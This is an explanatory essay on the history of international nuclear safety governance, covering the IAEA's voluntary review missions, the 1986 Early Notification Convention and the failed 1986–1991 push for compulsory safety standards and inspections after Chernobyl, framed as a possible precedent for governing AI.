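# Why Chernobyl and Fukushima did not make international nuclear safety review compulsory, and what that suggests for AI

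## Who is responsible for reactor safety, and what an international rule could require

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear installations and limiting the harm when one happens. Each country that runs nuclear power plants handles this under its own laws, with its own inspectors. After the accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and again after the one at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, some governments tried to make international safety standards, or safety reviews by foreign experts, compulsory for every country with reactors. The results were a duty to report accidents, a treaty of general principles whose members review one another, and a declaration without legal force. Governments may face much the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI) if an AI system causes serious harm.

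### National regulators and the IAEA

A company that wants to run a reactor needs a licence from its national regulator, which in the United States is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The regulator inspects the plant against national safety requirements and can suspend or withdraw the licence if the operator doesn't meet them. The operator is primarily responsible for running the plant safely. The state has to pass the necessary laws and give the regulator enough money and authority to enforce them when operators resist.

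The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, is the leading international body in the field. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and publishes safety standards, but it does not license reactors and cannot close one. Its founding treaty, the Statute of the IAEA, lets it apply those standards to its own operations and to projects that use materials, equipment or information it has supplied. The standards apply to a country's other nuclear activities only if that country asks.

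The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, examined the IAEA's position twice in the years after Chernobyl. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a 1988 briefing, found that the IAEA had "no regulatory role" and could do only what its member governments approved. According to a longer GAO report, *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), those governments approved only about $10 million for nuclear safety and radiation protection combined that year, out of a regular budget of $168 million.

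Later treaties kept this division of responsibility. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), the main treaty on reactor safety, requires each party to have a regulator that licenses and inspects, and its preamble reaffirms that responsibility rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* (2022), published more than ten years after Fukushima, still states that ultimate responsibility "rests entirely with that State".

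The IAEA's more than 200 safety standards cover a plant's whole life. According to *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a page by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, they do not bind states, and countries use them in different ways. Britain, for example, has measured its own safety principles against them. A standard becomes law when a country writes it into its regulations, and few countries did so in the years before Chernobyl. In 1983 the IAEA surveyed 62 member states that had nuclear power programmes or planned them. GAO found that only nine of those that replied had officially endorsed the standards or used them as a regulatory requirement. The nine included Portugal, Thailand and Turkey, which had no working nuclear plant, but not the United States, the Soviet Union, France or Japan. Another 19 countries used the standards as a source of information or for training.

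The IAEA does have compulsory inspections for safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* explains that legally binding agreements with 182 states (as of May 2023) give it the right and the obligation to see that safeguards cover all their nuclear material, though the five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer for safeguards. Its staff carried out nearly 3,000 of these checks on the ground in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But an IAEA team can enter a power plant to judge its safety only if the host government has asked it to come.

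### How a review mission works

When a government asks for a review, the IAEA sends a team of foreign experts who compare what they find with the agency's safety standards. There are two main kinds of review. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) visits a power plant, under a programme that began in 1982. An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission examines the national regulator and the laws behind it. The IAEA formed this service in the mid-2000s by combining several older ones.

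An IAEA team leader visits a plant 12 to 18 months before a review mission to agree with its managers on what the team will review. The IAEA's 2023 guide to these missions allows up to 16 outside experts, each with at least ten years in the nuclear field, and bars anyone of the host country's nationality. On site, they read procedures, interview staff and watch people at work, and they meet late each afternoon to compare their concerns. In 1991 a mission took about three weeks and cost about $60,000.

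The experts can make a recommendation, which identifies something the plant should improve, or a milder suggestion. They also record good practices that other plants might copy. They tie each recommendation and suggestion to a specific IAEA standard, so they judge the plant against the standards even where these have no legal force. But the team cannot order the plant to do anything, and the guide describes the exercise as "neither a regulatory inspection nor audit".

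In the 1980s, an OSART mission's report went to the host government for its exclusive use. Under the current procedure, described in the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, the plant and its regulator first comment on a draft. The final report is then restricted to them and the IAEA for 90 days, and the restriction ends after that unless the host country wants to keep it. About 18 months after the mission, a smaller team returns and grades the plant's response to each finding as resolved, satisfactory progress, or insufficient progress.

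Reviews of regulators work similarly. The regulator first assesses itself using the agency's method, then agrees with the agency on which facilities and activities the mission will cover, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)*. The IAEA has carried out more than 100 of these missions. The NRC hosted one in 2010. Twenty experts spent two weeks mostly at its headquarters, with visits to a regional office and two nuclear power stations. They made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions and identified 25 good practices, and the NRC published the report on its website.

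The IAEA thinks the missions make plants safer. It looked at 35 follow-up visits to plants between 2012 and 2018 and concluded that operators act promptly on what the reviewers find, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. This is decent evidence about plants whose governments wanted a review and then agreed to a second visit, but weak evidence about other plants. An NRC official told GAO in 1991 that a country could put forward its "best" reactors or ask for no visit at all. Teams had by then visited 61 of the world's 412 operating reactors. The gaps between visits can also be long. China had 32 reactors in operation when a follow-up team reviewed its regulator in 2016, and 59 by the next mission, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*.

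The host country decides whether to have a mission, which reactor it visits, what it covers, whether the public can read the report, and whether anyone comes back to check. A rule making reviews compulsory would have to specify which of these choices it took away. A treaty could oblige a country to accept a mission every ten years and still let it pick its newest reactor and keep the report private.

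### Five things a treaty can make compulsory

The word "binding" hides similar differences in the wider debate. A treaty on reactor safety can impose at least five separate obligations, and a government might accept one of them while regarding the next as an outrage. From the least intrusive to the most, they are:

1. Reporting an accident. The state must tell other countries what happened, where and when. It gives up some secrecy after the event, but it runs its plants as before.
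2. Reporting on its own safety system. At regular intervals the state must describe its laws, its regulator and its plants to other governments and take their questions. It writes the account itself, and nobody visits to see whether the account is true.
3. Admitting outside reviewers. Foreign experts see the plant or the regulator for themselves, whether or not the host would have invited them. They criticise, and the host decides what to do about the criticism.
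4. Meeting technical standards. The state must bring its reactors up to stated requirements, for example an emergency system to cool the core or a structure to hold in radioactive releases. For an old reactor without these features, this could mean a very expensive refit or closure.
5. Obeying an international regulator. An outside body decides whether a reactor may run, and its orders bind the government and the operator. No such body exists for power reactors.

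The order of the five obligations is approximate. A government might object less to a standard that nobody checks than to a foreign team in its control room, and so rank the fourth obligation below the third. Accepting a higher obligation also does not mean accepting the lower ones. A treaty could set detailed standards and let each country certify its own compliance, or it could require visits without an agreed standard for the visitors to apply. A treaty can attach penalties to any of the five obligations or to none.

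Worldwide treaties go only as far as the second obligation. The Early Notification Convention of 1986 covers the first and the Convention on Nuclear Safety covers the second, but each binds only the states that have joined it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety also contains general safety duties, which its preamble distinguishes from detailed standards. Outside reviewers and technical standards still play a large part in reactor safety, but each country chooses whether to use them.

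### The two accidents

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing a turbine generator during a scheduled shutdown of the plant's fourth reactor. They had withdrawn most of the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, and had switched off some of the safety systems. The power surged, explosions wrecked the reactor and its building, and the graphite in the core caught fire. Over ten days, wind and rain spread radioactive material across the western Soviet Union and much of Europe.

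The Soviet government estimated the release at about 50 million curies, an older unit of radioactivity. Thirty workers died within a few weeks. The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people that year and moved roughly 220,000 more later, according to *The Chernobyl accident*, a summary by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR). By the end of 1989 the Soviet Union had spent about $5.6 billion on the clean-up, moving people and a shell over the ruined reactor. The dollar figure is approximate because GAO had to extrapolate a rouble exchange rate.

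Other countries paid as well. Fallout contaminated crops far from Ukraine, and governments compensated their farmers. GAO collected figures for four of them:

| Country | Compensation to farmers after Chernobyl |
|---|---|
| West Germany | more than $100 million |
| Austria | nearly $70 million |
| Hungary | about $10 million |
| United Kingdom | about $10 million |

The total, around $190 million, is small compared with what the accident cost the Soviet Union. It is a minimum, because it covers only payments to farmers in four countries. These governments had no say in how the Soviet Union designed or ran the reactor, and the Soviet Union took two days to officially notify the IAEA of the accident. Austria, which had no nuclear power plants in operation, paid nearly seven times as much as Hungary, which had four reactors.

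On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed killed more than 20,000 people in Japan. They also knocked out the Fukushima Daiichi plant's power, both from the grid and on site, and three of its six reactors suffered severe core damage, according to the UN Information Service. More than 160,000 residents had to leave their homes, according to *Fukushima radiation unlikely to raise cancer rates, U.N. experts say*, a 2021 news report.

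UNSCEAR estimated that Fukushima released 100 to 500 petabecquerels of iodine-131 (2.7 to 13.5 million curies) and 6 to 20 petabecquerels of caesium-137, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Those figures cover only two substances, so they are not directly comparable with the Soviet total for Chernobyl. The doses people received are a better basis for comparison. World Nuclear News' *Latest data confirms 'indiscernible' impact of Fukushima radiation* reports UNSCEAR's judgement that the health risks were far lower than Chernobyl's because the public and workers had received much smaller doses. Caruso, an IAEA safety director, went further in the 2021 article *The IAEA's Contribution to Improved Nuclear Safety Over the Past Decades*, writing that no observed health effects from radiation could be attributed to the accident.

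Radiation doses from Fukushima were very small outside Japan. Slides published by the French radiation protection society, SFRP (2022), give UNSCEAR's figure for nearby countries as less than 0.01 millisieverts, well under a hundredth of what a person typically receives in a year from natural sources. At doses that low, a neighbouring government would have had little damage to compensate its own farmers for. Fukushima's harm fell mostly on Japan, whereas Chernobyl did large damage across borders.

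## The 1986 duty to report an accident

In 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, governments made accident reporting binding but none of the other four obligations that a reactor safety treaty can impose. The Early Notification Convention took effect on 27 October 1986, six months and a day after the reactor exploded. It took effect unusually quickly for a treaty because governments already had voluntary guidelines to work from and because they left the points they could not agree on vague or optional.

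### The guidelines that came before

In 1981 the United States began urging other countries to negotiate a worldwide treaty on responding to nuclear accidents. It made no progress for three years. According to GAO, many governments thought such a treaty would intrude on matters they regulated at home, and some were content with non-binding guidelines.

The IAEA published two sets of guidelines. A group of experts recommended them in June 1982, and the agency's Board of Governors, a smaller group of member states that oversees its work, approved the plan that September. The first set, published in January 1984, dealt with emergency help and advised countries to agree on points of contact and draw up joint contingency plans in advance. The second, *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), covered what to tell other countries when radioactive material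 might cross a border.

The 1985 guidelines failed when the Soviet Union took two days to inform the IAEA of the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA had published them in Russian, but an agency official told GAO that the Soviet Union had taken no active part in drafting either set. The delay angered Western European governments, and the European Parliament condemned the Soviet authorities for withholding prompt and precise information. The accident made it much harder to argue that guidelines were enough, although a treaty might not have made Soviet officials report any sooner. Later that year, Hungary's delegate said it was sad that the world had needed a major accident to reach even a preliminary consensus.

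### Four weeks of drafting

Australia proposed a notification treaty in early May, and the leaders of the seven big industrial democracies called for one at their Tokyo summit the same month. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system for the safe development of nuclear power, so even the government with the most reason to be embarrassed favoured action. On 21 May the Board of Governors ordered the drafting to begin.

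The experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, under the Dutch ambassador, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which contains the drafts and the minutes of the closing session, lists 62 states and 10 international organisations, slightly more than GAO counted. The agency's staff had prepared drafts for the experts to work from. China's delegate said that drafting international conventions in four weeks was unprecedented.

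The experts worked by consensus, so one government could have held up the text, and several had threatened to. Spain had said repeatedly that it would not join a treaty that covered only some kinds of accident, and Iran had said it would block one. Both gave way on the last day and put their complaints in the minutes, as did about a dozen others.

The treaty left out some useful provisions. Argentina's expert complained that the meeting had dropped an article under which countries in the path of a release would send contamination measurements to the IAEA, which could then have warned countries further downwind. Iran wanted the treaty to mention advance emergency planning but withdrew the idea when the United States objected. In Argentina's view, the binding text omitted some of what the voluntary guidelines had recommended.

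The IAEA's General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, adopted the treaty at a special session on 26 September 1986. Only three states had to consent for the treaty to enter into force, and a state could consent simply by signing, unless it said that its signature was subject to ratification. Three states consented by signing that same day, and the treaty took effect after the required thirty days. Argentina's expert called the low number of states required a "worrying indication" of the interests behind the treaty.

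The six-month figure is therefore a little misleading, since many states took much longer to join. Australia, which had done much to start the negotiations, ratified almost a year after signing, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Austria did not ratify until February 1988, when the US Senate was still considering the convention. Algeria signed in 1987 and ratified in 2004.

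The same experts drafted a companion treaty, the Assistance Convention, which took effect on 26 February 1987. It sets out how a country asks for help after a nuclear accident and how others provide it. A government that receives a request must answer promptly but may refuse, and if it helps, it can ask for its costs back. The country receiving the help directs the work on its own territory and, unless it has opted out, protects the foreign helpers from prosecution and most lawsuits. After Chernobyl, such requests had been left to chance. According to GAO, about four days after the accident, Soviet staff at the IAEA unofficially asked American colleagues where to buy a plastic film that would hold radioactive dust to the ground, and the Americans gave them the address of a US company. Luxembourg, which had no reactors but had a large plant near its border, objected to the treaty's reimbursement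 rules because a country that caused an accident could charge a neighbour for help cleaning it up.

### What a government has to report

The treaty's 17 articles take up six pages in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), an unofficial copy of the text. Most of the important provisions are in the first five articles.

Article 1 requires a government to report an accident if a release of radioactive material is under way or likely, and if the release has crossed or could cross an international border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The article covers power reactors, fuel factories, waste stores, shipments of fuel and waste, radioactive materials in medicine and industry, and the radioactive power sources on some spacecraft. It applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located",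 which includes those on naval vessels.

Under Article 2, the government must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that the release has affected or might affect. It can notify those states directly or through the agency. This first message gives the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. The agency must pass it on at once to the treaty's other parties, its own member states and any other country at risk.

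A fuller account has to follow promptly. Article 5 lists what goes into it, as far as the government has the information at the time:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved
- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the amount and composition of the release, and the height it reaches
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
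- measurements of radiation in the environment
- the steps taken or planned to protect people outside the site
- how the release will probably behave over time.

This information is most of what a neighbouring government would need to decide whether to keep children indoors or stop the sale of milk. The government reporting the accident must update its account as the emergency develops and, as far as reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected countries. Each party must also keep a contact point open at all hours. The reporting government can mark information as confidential, which restricts what recipients may do with it. Argentina's expert said this provision had begun as a promise to use the information only to protect people's health, and had turned into something quite different.

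The treaty sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report. Parties that disagree about its meaning must first negotiate. If they haven't settled the dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins. The IAEA can ask questions, but the treaty gives it no right to send inspectors.

### Who decides that an accident counts

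The treaty creates no duty to report an accident that lacks "radiological safety significance", but it does not define the phrase. The government of the country where the accident happens is the first to judge whether the accident qualifies, at a time when that government has strong reasons to hope it does not.

The Dutch expert pointed out in August 1986 that this government would have to judge what level of radiation is significant and how likely the release is to reach another country. Switzerland's expert added that European governments had applied the same international radiation limits in very different ways that summer. Canada, Portugal, Luxembourg and Austria also complained about the phrase. Italy's expert refused to accept the article and reserved Italy's position until the special session. GAO later reported that France and Italy feared the treaty would permit the same kind of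 delay as at Chernobyl.

In comments on GAO's 1988 report, the US State Department replied that the negotiators had left the phrase undefined on purpose. To use a numerical threshold, governments would first have to agree on how to model the spread of a release, which substances to count and how people would be exposed to them. Officials would then have to run the calculations almost instantly during an emergency, with poor data or none. The department thought this would discourage prompt and frank reporting.

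That is a good argument against a numerical threshold, but Italy had not asked for one. On 14 August 1986, Italy, Austria and Switzerland had proposed a different trigger. Under their draft, a government would have had to report an accident if it had taken emergency measures to protect its own population, or if the release might cross a border, whether or not it was significant. Neither condition requires a dose calculation, and a government knows whether it has ordered an evacuation. Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl plant, on 27 April, so under the draft they would have had no excuse for waiting until the next day to inform the IAEA.

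Some experts objected that the Italian draft went beyond what the Board had asked them to write. One could also object, more practically, that a government that must report abroad whenever it evacuates a village might hesitate to evacuate it. The Swiss expert thought reporting early was in a government's interest, since the facts would counter rumours and protect its tourist trade and exports.

The Netherlands accepted the final wording on the understanding that it covered any accident serious enough to need extensive protective measures outside the plant. Australia's expert said that governments should report when in doubt. These statements are in the minutes and might help a court interpret the treaty, but neither is in the treaty's text.

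### The exception for nuclear weapons

Weapons took up far more of the negotiators' time. Most delegations wanted the treaty to cover every nuclear accident, whatever the source. On 11 August seven countries, among them France, India and Japan, proposed wording broad enough to include a dropped warhead or a weapons test that leaked radiation. According to Australia's expert, two of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had opposed such broad coverage from the start. One was the United States. Until the day before the meeting closed, its expert had instructions to oppose even an implied reference to weapons.

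The American argument was partly about secrecy. The US expert also argued that accidents with weapons did not endanger the public enough to need detailed rules. India's expert replied that if such accidents were as unlikely as the weapons states believed, those states would have almost nothing to report, and so no reason to refuse. A report would also not have to reveal how a weapon worked, because other countries only needed to know that radioactive material was coming.

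Van Gorkom found a solution on the last day. The meeting added a one-sentence article, Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. The article imposes no obligation, so its value lay in the promises that came with it. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would report weapons accidents that could affect other countries, and France followed at the special session in September. All five governments confirmed this in formal statements when they signed.

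These were political commitments, public promises that created no legal obligation. France's promise referred to a statement in which its expert had said that states could withhold information for national security reasons. Japan's expert hoped that governments would treat Article 3 as a legal duty, but the wording does not support that reading. India accepted the compromise but complained that it had left the treaty with "congenital flaws". The IAEA Bulletin (1998) still described accidents involving weapons and weapons tests as the only exception to the duty to report.

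### The treaty in use

Information about the Fukushima accident reached other countries quickly. On the night of 11 March 2011, hours after the earthquake, the IAEA (2011) was passing on what Japanese authorities had told it about the three reactors that had been running. Its emergency centre issued a status report that day and had issued more than 130 by the end of the year.

Japanese authorities said at first that water still covered the fuel in all three reactors, but later analysis showed that the fuel in one had by then been uncovered for hours. This gives the State Department's argument some support, because officials applying a threshold based on the state of the reactor core would have reached the wrong answer that night.

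However, Japan did not report under the compulsory part of the treaty. According to a 2011 IAEA document, it provided the information under Article 3, the voluntary clause negotiators had added to deal with nuclear weapons. With hindsight, the very low doses outside Japan are consistent with voluntary reporting. But Article 1 also covers releases that *may* cross a border and *could* be significant, and on 11 March nobody could have ruled out such a release. If the worst reactor accident in 25 years did not clearly trigger the duty, it is hard to say which accidents would. Japan did not invoke the Assistance Convention either, although the IAEA had said on 14 March that it was coordinating offers of help within that treaty's framework.

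Japan wanted to tell other countries what was happening, so the legal basis made little difference in practice. The ruthenium release of 2017 better shows what happens when a government says nothing. In late September and early October that year, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in nuclear reactors. No government had reported an accident. The IAEA asked countries in the region whether anything on their territory could explain the readings, and none said it could. Modelling by European scientists pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia has its Mayak plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied there had been an accident there.

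If the scientists were right about Mayak, the release came from a reprocessing plant, a type of facility on the treaty's list. The release plainly crossed borders, but the amounts that reached other countries were too small to threaten anyone's health. Russia could therefore have argued that the release had no radiological safety significance for another state and that it had nothing to report. The draft from Austria, Italy and Switzerland would have ruled out that argument, because it covered any release that might cross a border. It still would not have given anyone outside Russia the right to go to the plant and check.

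Few countries with reactors have stayed outside the treaty, so its weakness is not a lack of members. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties: 132 countries, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), and three United Nations agencies. Thirty-one of the countries have at least one working nuclear power plant, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Iran.

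All these governments have accepted a duty that begins once an accident is under way. The treaty's preamble mentions measures to prevent accidents, but only to note that countries have been taking them and still are. No article requires a party to build a reactor differently, train its operators or let in an inspector. A government could run a dangerous plant and still comply fully, as long as it reported an accident if one happened. Finland's delegate told the special session that preventing accidents was much more important than limiting their consequences, and some governments were already asking for compulsory safety standards as well.

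## The first proposal for compulsory standards and inspections, 1986 to 1991

In 1986 Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory international safety standards for nuclear power plants, with inspections to check that countries met them. According to GAO's 1988 briefing, the three countries thought this would make another accident less likely and would make governments more open about what they required of their plants. No IAEA team had ever inspected the Chernobyl reactor, and experts in other countries knew too little about its design to judge how safe it was.

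Austria and West Germany suggested two existing IAEA activities as models. One was weapons safeguards, under which the IAEA decides when to inspect and the government has to let its inspectors in. Safety inspectors with the same powers could have visited a plant even if its government did not want it inspected.

The other model was the review mission, which needed an invitation. IAEA member states had several ideas for making the system stricter:

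- A country would have to accept a mission whenever the IAEA asked, and the agency would ask for a certain number each year.
- A country would promise to invite missions at regular intervals.
- IAEA staff would tell the Board of Governors when a plant had ignored a mission's advice.

None of these ideas would have let a mission give orders, and its report would have stayed confidential unless the host decided otherwise.

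### Who spoke for and against

Governments argued about prevention at the special session of September 1986, where they adopted the accident-reporting treaty. According to the IAEA's minutes, Finland's delegate said that reactors had to be safe and the public had to be convinced that they were. International standards would help, he or she said, as would international checks that countries complied with them. Norway asked for strict international requirements on how countries build, run and maintain their plants. It wanted these to cover existing plants as well as new ones, which would have been much more expensive for the owners.

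Ireland had the most detailed scheme. Its delegate said that countries with nuclear power owed their neighbours an assurance that their plants were safe, and that international verification was the best way to give it. The IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1987) shows that Ireland had proposed an international safety inspectorate before Chernobyl, one of whose main jobs would have been to inspect national regulators. Ireland also wanted a country to be able to demand an inspection of a neighbour's plant after a worrying release of radioactivity. Britain suggested a milder version, in which IAEA teams would peer-review regulators. The agency later offered such reviews, but only by invitation.

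France opposed any move to put reactor safety under international control. Its delegate argued that each country had to bear full responsibility for its own plants, because sharing that responsibility would weaken it and make the plants less safe. He did not object to foreign advice, and said France had been the first country to open a plant to IAEA teams to help develop the review missions. Canada's delegate said that countries alone could and should make sure their plants met the strictest standards. Brazil also insisted that the final responsibility lay with the state.

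Some governments distrusted their critics' motives. Iraq's delegate warned against using accidents as a pretext for attacking a country's technical competence. Cuba was building its first nuclear plant, with Soviet technology, and its delegate complained that the country's enemies were already campaigning against it, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1987). A government in that position could easily expect its opponents to use a compulsory inspection against it. Austria's sponsorship was unlikely to reassure such governments, because its foreign minister considered nuclear energy in its present form unsafe, a view that Saudi Arabia's delegate cited.

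The table compares the positions of eight governments with the number of reactors each country had, using GAO's count for February 1987.

| Country | Operating power reactors | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0 | Mandatory standards with inspections |
| Ireland | 0 | International checks on safety standards |
| Norway | 0 | Strict international requirements for old and new plants |
| Finland | 4 | Mandatory standards with inspections |
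| West Germany | 21 | Mandatory standards with inspections |
| Canada | 18 | Each country ensures the safety of its own plants |
| France | 49 | No international control |
| United States | 100 | No mandatory standards or inspections |

Austria, Ireland and Norway could ask for strict rules without bearing the expense of meeting them, but the rules that Finland and West Germany proposed would have applied to the 25 reactors they had between them. The delegate of Byelorussia, a Soviet republic with its own seat at the IAEA, also called for minimum safety requirements, so governments did not divide neatly into East and West.

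### The experts' meeting of November 1986

That November, the IAEA brought together more than 170 experts from 48 countries to decide which safety measures should come first and whether it was feasible to make some of the agency's standards binding minimum rules.

GAO's briefing gives two conflicting accounts of what the experts concluded about binding rules. In one place it says that they proposed turning some standards into minimum binding rules or guidelines "to which member states might commit themselves". But it also lists among their main conclusions that safety should remain principally a national responsibility and that mandatory international rules were not necessary. The list is more detailed and fits better with what followed. The experts may have meant that governments could volunteer to be bound but did not need to be compelled.

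They also recommended international standards for training control room operators, better guidance on fire protection and reactor testing, more review missions, and a better system for sharing incident reports. Several of these addressed what had gone wrong at Chernobyl, but none obliged a government to do anything.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, was more open to binding rules. He thought it might be feasible to turn some of the standards into "general binding minimum rules or principles". This was a smaller step than Austria wanted, because governments have plenty of room to interpret a general principle. Nobody had made a specific proposal by the time GAO reported in 1988. This was probably due more to a lack of support than a lack of material, since the IAEA had about 60 published codes and guides to draw on.

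### The case against compulsion

GAO heard many of the opposing arguments from American officials. The US ambassador to the IAEA said that in most countries safety standards and inspections were "jealously guarded national prerogatives". This accurately describes how governments felt, but not why they should have kept those prerogatives. France's reason was that if a foreign inspector approves a reactor, the operator and the national regulator may take the approval as proof of safety and check less carefully themselves. The danger is smaller if the inspector only reports faults, as review missions do.

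Supporters pointed out that governments already accepted compulsory inspections under safeguards. The US State Department replied that safeguards had a very different purpose. Safeguards inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, while safety inspectors have to judge whether a plant is safe enough, which depends partly on how much a country is willing to spend to reduce a risk to its public. American officials regarded this as a fundamental question of public policy. That is a good reason to leave the final decision to the national government, but it doesn't justify refusing inspections.

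The variety of reactor designs was another problem. The United States used two types of water-cooled reactor, other countries used heavy water or gas, and only the Soviet Union had reactors of the Chernobyl type. An international inspectorate would have needed experts in all of them. This is a strong objection to detailed technical rules, but a much weaker one to Ireland's idea of inspecting regulators, because a foreign team can judge whether a regulator has enough staff and independence without knowing every design. There were also fewer regulators to inspect than reactors, since the 396 reactors were in 26 countries.

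The State Department also expected safety inspections to cost more than safeguards, because the IAEA would have to set up a new group of inspectors. The agency spent $38 million on safeguards in 1986. IAEA officials had not estimated the cost of safety inspections, but they thought it would be a small fraction of the cost of building and running the world's reactors.

A rough calculation supports the IAEA officials. At the 1991 price of about $60,000 a mission, sending one to each of the world's 412 reactors every five years would have cost about $5 million a year. Proper inspections would have had to be more thorough, but even at five times the price they would have cost less than safeguards.

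Finding the people would have been harder. With at least ten experts in each team, the same programme would have needed more than 800 experts a year for three weeks each. A former chairman of the NRC doubted that the IAEA could recruit enough qualified inspectors, and the manager of the review missions feared that the agency might take them from its safeguards work. Developing countries worried about losing technical assistance, the main reason many of them had joined the IAEA. Egypt's delegate had told the special session that new safety programmes should not come at the expense of that assistance.

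The United States also argued that compulsory standards would be weak. It resisted putting them in an international agreement because of what the State Department called the tendency to settle on the "lowest common denominator". The department didn't explain how this would happen, but one way is through the need for consent. Countries with bad reactors would have to agree to the rules, and they would prefer rules that their reactors already met, so negotiators could end up lowering the standard until everyone would sign. A government with a dangerous plant could then say that it complied with international law, and a power company in a stricter country could ask why it had to do more than the rest of the world.

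This was a sound prediction about negotiations. Governments had recently left out of the accident-reporting treaty some provisions that the voluntary guidelines contained, in order to reach consensus. In its 1991 report, GAO likewise expected that binding standards would have to exempt some old Soviet-designed reactors, with a timetable for improving or closing them later.

It is less clear that a low standard would have done harm. A minimum does not stop a country from doing more, and Canada's delegate said that his country's standards had gone beyond the IAEA's from the start. American reactors would still have needed a licence from the NRC. A weak treaty could have given bad reactors undeserved respectability, but the people living near them had no binding international standard to protect them anyway. The State Department also wanted to remain free to promote American practice, which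 an international standard might have made harder.

In 1988 GAO reported a "nearly unanimous" belief among IAEA members that international standards backed by inspections would infringe national sovereignty. This seems inconsistent with the support for the idea at the special session, unless some governments thought the infringement worthwhile. But GAO was right that the members were unlikely to agree to such a system. The United States, France and Canada had 167 of the 396 reactors, so a treaty without them would have left out much of the industry.

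### What the voluntary reviews covered

IAEA members chose to pay for more voluntary work instead. They added $2.3 million to the agency's nuclear safety programme for 1987 and an estimated $4 million for 1988. The extra money included funds for 17 review missions in 1988, but GAO later listed only five missions to operating plants that year. Between 1984 and 1991, the agency also sent 13 missions to plants under construction.

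By September 1991 the IAEA had carried out 34 missions to operating plants in 19 countries since the programme began. They had covered only a small part of the world's reactors:

| Group of reactors | Operating, June 1991 | Reviewed by September 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 412 | 61 (15%) |
| Soviet-designed | 61 | 13 (21%) |
| Chernobyl-type | 16 | 0 |
| United States | 111 | 4 (4%) |

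The missions typically reached six or seven reactors a year. At that rate, the rest would have taken at least another 50 years. The host country chose the reactor, so the IAEA could not send its teams first to the plants that worried it most. The Soviet Union had invited one mission to an operating plant, but not to a reactor of the type that had exploded at Chernobyl. A different kind of IAEA team, which investigates particular incidents, did visit two reactors of that type at Ignalina.

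Countries that had not invited a mission did not always have something to hide. Belgium and Switzerland, with 12 reactors between them, had never had one either. The IAEA had also made only 11 follow-up visits, so for most of the plants its teams had reviewed, it had no detailed first-hand knowledge of whether anyone had acted on the advice.

Compulsory visits would have corrected the choice of plants and the lack of follow-up. They would have done less about the most dangerous reactors, because the problems with these were already well known, according to the NRC. Forty older Soviet-designed reactors lacked basic safety features. Some had no emergency system to cool the core and no structure to contain a radioactive release. The countries that ran them were short of money for improvements and often had few other sources of electricity. Finland, which was richer, had fitted its two Soviet-designed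 reactors with Western-style safety features. In 1990 the chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body founded after Chernobyl, suggested that Western standards would require closing the older reactors immediately.

The voluntary system had some success in Bulgaria. IAEA experts examined the four oldest reactors at the Kozloduy plant in 1991 and found them in poor condition and short of skilled operators. By September the government planned to shut down two of the plant's reactors. However, it had accepted the experts' visit and was looking for foreign help, so the case is weak evidence of how governments that wanted neither would respond.

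East Germany shows what binding standards could do. Its delegate told the special session in 1986 that the country had never had a major operating incident and that safety had always come first. No review mission ever went to its operating reactors. After Germany reunified in 1990, the authorities shut down four reactors at Greifswald because they could not meet West German safety standards. Closing them under a treaty would have been much harder, because the East German government would still have been there to object and would have had to replace the electricity itself.

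### The call for a treaty in 1991

By 1991 compulsory standards had more support. In 1987 the World Commission on Environment and Development, a body reporting to the UN General Assembly, called for minimum safety standards and international inspection of reactors. In 1989 an international trade union confederation asked for regular, independent examination of plants. In September 1991 Blix said that people were increasingly asking whether some standards should become mandatory.

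GAO's 1988 briefing had described the dispute without recommending a change of policy. In November 1991, GAO advised the Secretary of State to reassess American opposition to mandatory standards, partly because the international climate might lead other IAEA members to adopt them anyway. It also wanted the United States to propose that the IAEA have more say in which reactors it reviewed, carry out more reviews, and routinely check whether plants had followed its recommendations. GAO did not recommend that the United States accept mandatory standards, and the State Department did not have to follow its advice.

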